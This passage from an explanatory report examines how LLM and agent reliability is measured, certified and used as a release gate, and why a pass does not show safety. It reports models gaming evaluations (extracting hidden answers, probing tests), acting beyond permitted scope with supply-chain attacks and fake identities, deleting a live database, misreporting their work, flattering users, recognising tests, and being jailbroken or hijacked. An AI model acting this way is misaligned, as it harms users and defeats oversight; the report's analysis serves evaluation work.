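If the clinic wanted an error rate of at most 1%, even the strictest cut-off would fail, and the assistant would have to refer everything. A larger test wouldn't help if the true error rate among unanimous answers is 1.5%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a formal lower bound on how often a system must abstain. For example, if an assistant is wrong on 10% of questions and may be wrong on at most 5% of those it answers, it has to refer at least 5.3% of questions, even with a score that identifies every mistake.

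### Why a candidate set isn't enough

Cohorte AI's engineering course teaches a system that uses candidate sets to route answers to automatic approval, a quick human check or a full review. The coverage guarantee does not justify automatically approving every answer that is the only candidate in its set.

A system with a 90% coverage target might return one candidate answer for 600 of 1,000 questions and two candidates for the other 400. If 80 of the single candidates are wrong and 20 of the pairs don't contain a correct answer, 100 of the 1,000 sets lack a correct answer, so coverage is exactly 90%. But if the single candidates are approved automatically, the error rate among approved answers is 80/600, or 13.3%.

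*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same distinction between set coverage and the error rate among accepted answers. It names two methods that control that error rate, COIN and LEC. COIN also uses upper confidence bounds, while LEC is designed to give less cautious cut-offs. A team could use TrustGate's consensus value as the score in such a procedure but would have to calibrate the cut-off separately.

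Some questions shouldn't be answered. If a doctor asks for a dose without giving the patient's weight, the question is unanswerable even if the model gives the same reply ten times. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore uses two scores, one for whether the question can be answered and one for whether the answer is right, and answers only if both are high enough. With a cut-off on answerability alone, the upper bound on the wrong-answer rate was still between 31% and 47% for the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

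### What a useful record contains

Whoever receives a label needs enough information to decide whether it applies to their question. A record for the clinic's assistant might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 3.2, with the versions of its model, prompt and documents, and the name of the host |
| Question population | Random sample of adult-medicine questions from clinic staff, June to August 2026 |
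| Answer scored | Majority of ten replies |
| Questions tested and correct | 500 tested, 474 correct |
| Lower confidence bound | 92.9% (one-sided, 95%) |
| Grader | Two pharmacists, working independently |
| Test date and expiry | 1 September 2026, expires 1 October 2026 |

A program that checks the population field would not apply the result to a question about a child. The grader field matters because two pharmacists and a cheap language model could give the same answers very different scores.

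Cohorte AI's documentation for TrustGate's certification result lists the reliability level, the numbers of calibration and test questions, several coverage figures, the average number of replies and the estimated cost. The exported file adds a timestamp and the version of TrustGate. The list has no field for the version of the tested service, the question population, the grader, a lower bound or an expiry date. If the level follows the preprint's definition, a recipient can use it to work out the number of correct answers and calculate the lower bound, but she still can't tell who graded the answers or where the questions came from.

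If the system also offers evidence about individual answers, each response needs four more fields: the number of replies, the share that agreed, the cut-off, and the upper bound on the error rate above that cut-off. The clinic could then show "9 of 10 replies agreed; at most 3.7% of answers like this are wrong (95% bound)". The bound still applies to the average over a group of answers, but that group is much closer to the doctor's case than all questions to the service.

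### What a signature or registry entry proves

The clinic's supplier can sign the record digitally. It uses a private key to compute a signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If a reseller changed 474 to 494, the check would fail.

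A valid signature doesn't show that the supplier ran the test properly. The supplier could have tested 20 versions of the question list and signed only the best result, or graded its own answers generously. The signature also stays valid after the certificate expires, so a program has to check the date separately. Since the signature covers the record and not the live answer, the supplier could attach a genuine certificate to the output of a cheaper model.

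A public registry that timestamps entries and never deletes them can prove that a record existed by a certain date and expose later changes. It can reveal repeated testing only if suppliers have to register each test before they see the result. An entry is an endorsement only if the registry's operator checks the evidence.

Some tools try to preserve the evidence as well as the verdict. The software package *assay-core 3.9.0* produces a tamper-evident archive that others can verify offline, and a "trust card" that classifies individual claims by the strength of their evidence. Its documentation deliberately avoids a single "safety score". In the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that lets agents find and call each other, an "agent card" lists an agent's skills, and its publisher can sign the card. The signature authenticates the description but doesn't show how well the agent performs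 a listed skill, such as answering medical questions.

### Accuracy declarations under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A shop's support agent would normally not count as high-risk.

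The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general minimum, and it doesn't require a confidence figure for each answer. A declared figure of 94.6% would describe the system as a whole, much like TrustGate's passthrough label. The supplier would still have to say which questions and which kind of answer the figure covers.

### How people and programs use the information

Labels can change people's behaviour even when they carry little information. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a certification label increased people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. That helps if the service deserves the trust, but it would do harm if the response were a wrong answer about antibiotics.

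Information about the individual answer can work better, though not always. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people a confidence score for each prediction. The scores helped people judge when to trust the model, but this alone didn't make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them a fictional AI search engine to help. When the engine's answers were worded to express doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. None of these experiments tested a label like TrustGate's, so its effect on doctors or shoppers is unknown.

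A program can follow stricter rules than a person would. Before the clinic's software shows an answer, it can check the signature, compare the running version with the certified one, and confirm that the certificate hasn't expired and that the question belongs to the tested population. If any check fails or a field is missing, the software should treat the service as uncertified. If they all pass, it compares the lower bound with the clinic's minimum to decide whether to use the service at all. If the bound meets the minimum, the software uses the agreement among the replies to decide whether to show this answer or call a pharmacist.

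The pharmacists will see the referred questions but not the answers that the software accepts, and the self-consistent errors are among those accepted answers. So the software should also send them a random sample of accepted answers. A 2% sample of 900 answers a day adds 18 reviews a day, or about 540 a month, which is enough to recalculate the error bound monthly.

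## What a single reliability number leaves out

A release pipeline needs a yes-or-no decision, and a single number with a pass mark provides one without further discussion. If three of a release's five scores rise and two fall, someone has to decide on release day whether that counts as an improvement, and a team under pressure can usually find a reason to ship. Setting a pass mark in advance removes that choice. A single number also lets a buyer rank two suppliers, provided both used the same questions and the same grader, and it is useful to managers who don't read test reports. It can also be measured more precisely on the same testing budget, because the whole budget goes into one estimate.

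The drawback is that agents that behave very differently can get the same number.

### Two agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose the shop is choosing between two support agents. The *steady* agent answers 90% of questions correctly every time and the other 10% never. The *erratic* agent has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each attempt. Other measures separate them sharply:

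| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all eight runs succeed | 90% | 43% |
| Chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds | 90% | almost 100% |
| Reliability level from ten replies, on a large test | about 90% | about 99.9% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. The erratic agent scores much higher on Mouzouni's reliability level because that measure uses a majority vote, but the steady agent scores much higher in the second row.

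Both rankings can be useful. If the shop takes a vote before it answers, the erratic agent is the better choice. If an agent has to check the day's refunds every night without supervision, an unbroken run of successes matters more. The steady agent's mistakes are also easier to manage, because the shop can find the questions it always gets wrong and send them to a person.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test looks up and changes records in a database while following a written policy. A run succeeds if the final database matches the correct one and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

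To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes and calculates

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and squaring overestimates pass^2 on average. A team that uses TrustGate can calculate pass^8 from the ten replies it already collects for each question.

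On the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. If it had always solved the same tasks, pass^8 would also have been 61%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore somewhere between these two cases.

Those results are historical, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026) uses it to evaluate agents that call tools. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by single-run accuracy to separate consistency from ability. This ratio would be 1 for the steady agent and 0.81 for the erratic one. It would also be 1 for an agent that always solved the same 10% of tasks and no others, so it should be reported alongside accuracy. The pass^k score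 also depends on k, and the erratic agent scores 73% at k = 3 but 43% at k = 8.

### Twelve measurements of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues measure much more than repeated success. Their twelve metrics all run from 0 to 1, with higher values better, and cover their four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What the researchers do | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether results, types of action, order of actions, and costs stay the same |
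| Robustness | Inject faults, change data formats, paraphrase instructions | How much accuracy survives each change |
| Predictability | Ask the agent for its confidence after each task | Whether confidence matches accuracy and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a language model read the record of each run | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how seriously |

For *outcome consistency*, the researchers take the agent's success rate p on each of T tasks and calculate

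$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1 to the consistency score, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. With enough runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. Five runs give an estimate that is somewhat too high. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

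Each robustness metric divides accuracy after a change by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If paraphrasing the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its *prompt robustness* is 0.9. For predictability, the main metric is based on the Brier score. It compares the stated confidence c on each task with the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-y_t)^2$$

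The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that have to search the web, read files and run code, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They removed the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, and this improved most agents' predictability. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports success looks overconfident.

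Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nothing on GAIA. The individual dimensions moved differently:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order.
- Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. But on GAIA, recent models were no better at telling which particular tasks they had failed, and some were worse.
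- Most models coped well with faults and changed data formats, while their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied widely.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score rises slowly partly because of how the researchers define it. Suppose a model used to fail a task every time and now solves it in half its attempts. The model has become more useful, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. The Brier metric has the opposite bias. An agent that always states its average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time, although it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones in either case. The score therefore depends more on ability than the researchers intend.

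The good results for faults are also weaker evidence than they look. The test was meant to disrupt 20% of calls to outside tools, but according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software itself retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter a fault in about one task in five, so it could do nothing to handle faults and still keep most of its accuracy.

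With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. The researchers also acknowledge that they tried only one agent design per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

They also argue that current agents need a separate reliability score. They accept that a model that never failed would not need one, but point out that current agents are far from that, and that two agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. They don't claim that every dimension is always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be highly consistent but not very useful.

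The paper warns about three kinds of misuse. Developers could optimize for the metrics without fixing the underlying faults. An agent could score well while consistently pursuing the wrong goal. And a company could deploy an agent on the basis of a good score alone, when that should be only one of its requirements.

### How the scoring rule changes the number

Even a precisely defined measure can depend on how its designers choose to score awkward cases. In the revised version of their paper, published at the ICML conference in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the earlier calculation of outcome consistency. A passage in the appendix still describes a different calculation, which adjusts for the greatest variation possible at the agent's level of accuracy. Under that calculation, the erratic agent would score 0 instead of 0.64.

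METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found a much larger difference in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It was estimating the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

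METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The second interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

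A release gate can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 refund tasks. It completes 80 properly and fails 8. In the other 12, the customer gets the right refund, but the agent uses a function reserved for staff. Its score is 80% if those 12 count as failures, 92% if they count as successes and 91% if the shop leaves them out. With a 90% pass mark, the release is blocked only if they count as failures. The shop should choose the rule before the test and publish all three counts with the score, so that readers can recalculate it under another rule.

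### Profiles and composites

Instead of a single number, a *profile* keeps the dimensions separate and sets a minimum for each. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. They want stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person checks. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be acceptable as an assistant but not on its own.

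A *composite* is a weighted average of the dimensions. It keeps the convenience of one number but lets a strength in one dimension offset a weakness in another. In Rabanser and colleagues' overall score, outcome consistency and prompt robustness each count for one-ninth. If the steady and erratic agents were alike in every respect except outcome consistency, their scores would differ by only 0.04, although their pass^8 differs by 47 points. An agent whose accuracy fell from 90% to 63% whenever customers rephrased their questions would lose only 0.03 from its overall score.

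Which agent ranks first can depend on the weights. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 0.6 for robustness, while another scores 0.78 for all three. With equal weights, the first agent leads 0.80 to 0.78. If robustness gets half the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the second leads 0.78 to 0.75.

A profile avoids this, but it blocks more good versions. Suppose the shop measures four success rates, such as accuracy on ordinary, rephrased, incomplete and multi-part questions, with 50 questions for each. The profile requires a reliability level of 90% on each set, while the composite requires 90% on all 200 questions together. If the four results are independent, the chances of passing are:

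| True success rates | Profile with four minimums | Composite with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on all four | 65% | over 99% |
| 95% on three, 85% on one | 8% | 89% |

Most agents with a serious weakness in one area pass the composite, and about a third of the agents with no serious weakness fail the profile. Doubling the test to 100 questions per measure raises the good agent's chance of meeting all four minimums to 89%. If the same versions tend to do well or badly on every measure, the profile blocks fewer good versions than the table suggests, but the shop can't assume they do.

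More measures also need more runs. Rabanser and colleagues' protocol uses at least twelve runs per task: five ordinary runs, five with paraphrases, at least one with faults and at least one with changed formats. At Bhardwaj's \$5 to \$15 per run for a complex agent, twelve runs of 50 tasks would cost \$3,000 to \$9,000. That is not much more than the \$2,500 to \$7,500 for TrustGate's ten replies to the same 50 tasks, and it covers more kinds of failure.

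A team can also gate on one measure and only monitor the others. GitLab's *CI Expert Agent*, a plan for an agent that writes pipeline configurations, bases the release decision on whether the agent wrote a correct configuration. It excludes failures in the customer's own tests and environment, which the agent doesn't control. Other measures, such as whether users look at the results, are diagnostics that can't block the release. Gating on one measure avoids the extra false blocks, but a decline in a diagnostic has no effect unless somebody is responsible for acting on it.

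### Checklist certificates

A checklist certificate records that an agent and the company behind it meet a list of requirements. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, privacy and reliability. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, outside auditors assess the company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate.

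The list covers safeguards that no accuracy score measures, since an agent could answer every question correctly without having any of them. For an agent that might make an unauthorized refund, AIUC's example includes a list of permitted tools, a limit on transactions, a log of every tool call, and a test in which an assessor tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

The certificate gives less information about how often the agent is right. According to ElevenLabs, a certified company, the reliability area has only four requirements: safeguards against invented answers, restrictions on unsafe tool calls, and outside tests of each. One of these, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires expert testing for invented answers at least every three months and a report of the results. A buyer who wants to know how many answers the agent invented has to ask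 for that report, because certification alone doesn't reveal the number.

Descriptions of the certificate also differ. BSI, which carries out audits for the certificate, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it helps organizations show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in business. AIUC more cautiously says that certification ordinarily means conformity with specified criteria and shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety.

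In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser questions the certification's independence. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would bear losses caused by the agents they certify. That reason is weak if they sell little insurance on those agents.

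Audits are also too infrequent to serve as a release gate. AIUC-1 has a full audit once a year and technical tests every quarter, but AIUC advises banks to reassess the affected controls after events such as a new model version or a changed system prompt. A company that edits its agent's prompt every week would therefore still need its own automatic test between audits.

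## What a pass can show about safety

When the shop's agent passes its release gate, a manager may conclude that it is safe to deploy. That conclusion depends on five premises, and a reliability test doesn't establish any of them:

- The test covers the outcomes that would do harm.
- All failures are about equally serious.
- A rare failure would have shown up in the test.
- Nobody chooses inputs in order to make the agent fail.
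- The agent behaves in use as it did under test.

### Reliable systems that do harm

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so each would have passed a reliability test. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, because safety depends on how the parts interact.

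An AI model can also be dangerous because it is good at its task. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. The models had to take control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A gate that measured task success would rank both Astra models far above Sol, although they would be much more dangerous to a company under attack.

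A perfect score on 12 runs has a 95% lower confidence bound of only 78%. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal services earlier than intended. The result doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company.

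A system can also be unreliable and fairly safe. Suppose the shop has a second agent that can only look up orders and hands the customer to staff whenever it gets stuck. If it gets stuck on 40% of requests, a 90% gate would block it, although the only harm to those customers is a few minutes of waiting.

The best reply to Leveson is that in some jobs the failure itself is the hazard. If the clinic's assistant has to warn doctors about drug allergies, every missed warning could injure a patient, so a more reliable assistant is safer. Aviation regulators set numerical targets for this reason. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But this argument only supports using a reliability figure that measures the dangerous failure itself. A level of 94.6% across all the clinic's questions gives almost no information about missed allergy warnings.

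### Harms that the test doesn't measure

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the update's scores on prepared tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive reactions.

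A stricter pass mark wouldn't have helped. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the fault probably raised the score OpenAI relied on. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so training and testing both favoured agreeable answers.

OpenAI changed its launch review afterwards. Until then, it had used tests for invented answers and deception mostly to track progress. It promised to block releases over such problems, and over problems with reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or the testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

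The company made the opposite decision in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

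The improvement and the faults may be related. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. A gate based only on task success would probably have rated GPT-6.1 Astra above its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press reports don't give a number for that bar.

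OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its system card (the company's published safety report), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 and not the shelved GPT-6.1, it doesn't show how far OpenAI had fixed that model's faults.

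### Actions that nobody requested

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it for a harm that an ordinary task test would overlook. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model.

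Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no live systems were involved. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI reported the opposite order from its own tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model may break fewer rules in everyday work but more in a difficult security task. A team that chose between the models using only one of these tests would be assuming that the test resembles how the team will use the model.

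A model may also break a rule and still get a successful result, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. In a separate AISI study of security tasks, reported by The Decoder, all five models took prohibited shortcuts in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

To support the premise that its test covers the harmful outcomes, the shop has to start from the harms. It can list how the agent could harm a customer, the company or a stranger, then check that at least one test would detect each item. The list for the refund agent might include paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's address and cancelling an order without permission. The list won't include harms nobody has thought of, so the shop also needs testers who use the agent freely and have the authority to delay a release.

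### Failures that differ in severity

Suppose two versions of the shop's agent each get 474 of 500 questions right. They have the same reliability level, even if one version's 26 mistakes are all vague answers about gift cards and the other's are 25 such answers and one deletion of a customer's account.

Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which Replit's programming assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions that forbade it. Their safety score takes severity into account. It is

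$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. This is an improvement on counting every failure equally, but it still allows many small harms to balance a large one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks. The weights imply that deleting an account is only four times as bad as a trivial breach, and few customers would agree.

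A profile avoids this by setting a separate limit for each class of failure. The shop might accept vague answers on up to 5% of questions but no deleted accounts. A test can support the first limit fairly well, but the second is much harder to demonstrate.

### Failures too rare to appear

If an agent fails dangerously on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent trials contain no such failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

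$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so the true rate after 500 clean trials may well be zero. But the test can easily miss a failure that matters. If the agent reveals a stranger's address once in every 1,000 replies, and the shop gets 2,000 questions a day, that happens about twice a day. A test of 500 single replies would have a 61% chance of missing the problem.

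Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 474,000. At \$0.03 a request, 300,000 trials cost \$9,000. At Bhardwaj's \$5 to \$15 for a run of a complex agent, they cost \$1.5 million to \$4.5 million. Somebody also has to check the outputs, which would take 1,000 hours at the twelve seconds per item that Cohorte AI assumes.

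TrustGate collects ten replies per question, but the test still covers only 500 questions, so it can miss a particular kind of question that leads to harmful replies. The majority vote can also hide the one reply in ten that reveals an address, so the team should search all the replies for harmful ones before taking the vote.

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered the extremely low failure rates that aircraft software needs. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the same arithmetic requires about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on a single machine. They also rejected running several separately written programs side by side as a way to avoid such a long test. This would work only if the programs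 failed independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates without an equally long test.

Littlewood and Strigini expressed the difficulty as a bet in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give about even odds that it will run for the same time again. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of m more clean trials after n clean ones is

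$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 500 clean trials, this gives about a 50% chance that the next 500 will all be clean, and only a 0.5% chance that the next 100,000 will be. Any higher estimate has to be based on other knowledge, such as how the engineers built the system or what it physically cannot do.

Most AI services don't need the safety record of an aircraft, and newer methods get more information from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test question produces a particular harmful output. This distinguishes a question with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply from one with no chance, which look the same in an ordinary test. The method fits a statistical curve to how the highest probabilities in the sample grow with the number of questions, then extends it to much larger numbers of questions.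 In the paper's experiments, the forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as had been tested.

The forecast is still an extrapolation, not a bound. It applies only to behaviours the tester has already named and to questions from the same source, and it fails if a new kind of question doesn't follow the curve. Such small probabilities are also easier to measure with access to the model's internals than through an endpoint, where the tester may have to ask each question thousands of times. For a tester with only an endpoint, the method may be most useful for finding the questions that come closest to causing harm.

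### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All these calculations treat questions as random draws. Suppose one message in a million makes the shop's agent pay a refund it shouldn't. Ordinary customers would send such a message about once every 500 days, but a fraudster who discovers it can send it a hundred times in an afternoon.

In July 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites. The complete attack worked about half the time, but a random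 sample of ordinary requests would almost certainly not have included it.

Attackers can also automate the search for *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions. In February 2026, AISI described a technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Neither Rabanser and colleagues' reliability metrics nor Mouzouni's guarantee covers deliberate attacks.

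The assumption that nobody will attack a service is more plausible if only a few trusted employees can use it. Even then, an attacker may hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A public service needs *red-teaming*, in which skilled testers try to make it fail. The testers should report how long they had, what access they had and what they tried. If they find nothing in two weeks, that is real evidence, but we can't calculate a confidence bound from it because their attacks aren't a random sample of those that others will invent.

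### Behaviour under test

A reliability test also assumes that the model would have given real customers the same answers. Models can sometimes recognise a test from its artificial wording or surroundings, and some reason about how a grader will score them. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated in 16% of samples that it was in an alignment evaluation, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast.

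The lower figure isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI observed more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores may therefore mean that alignment is getting worse. That would follow if the newer model behaves better when it notices a test, but the scores alone can't show whether it does.

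Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look less safe than it is. AISI considers such awareness the main limitation of its supply-chain experiment. According to Eastern Eye, Astra sometimes recognised that an action was outside its scope but went ahead because it believed the action was harmless. If it believed this because it had noticed the simulation, 29.2% may be too high for real systems. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

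This probably matters little for questions about delivery times, because there is no obvious reason the model would answer test questions differently from real ones. It matters more for an agent that could finish its task faster by breaking a rule.

One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI removed identifying details from recent conversations, had the new model write the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. Digital Today reports that models recognised the test much less often with this approach. OpenAI says that the simulation's estimate of how common a behaviour would be after release was off by a factor of ten or more for only one type of behaviour. The shop could replay its own logs in the same way. But OpenAI acknowledges that real traffic changes over time and that the original conditions are hard to reconstruct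 faithfully.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later gave a similar warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider this absence together with the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Prohibitions, permissions and monitoring

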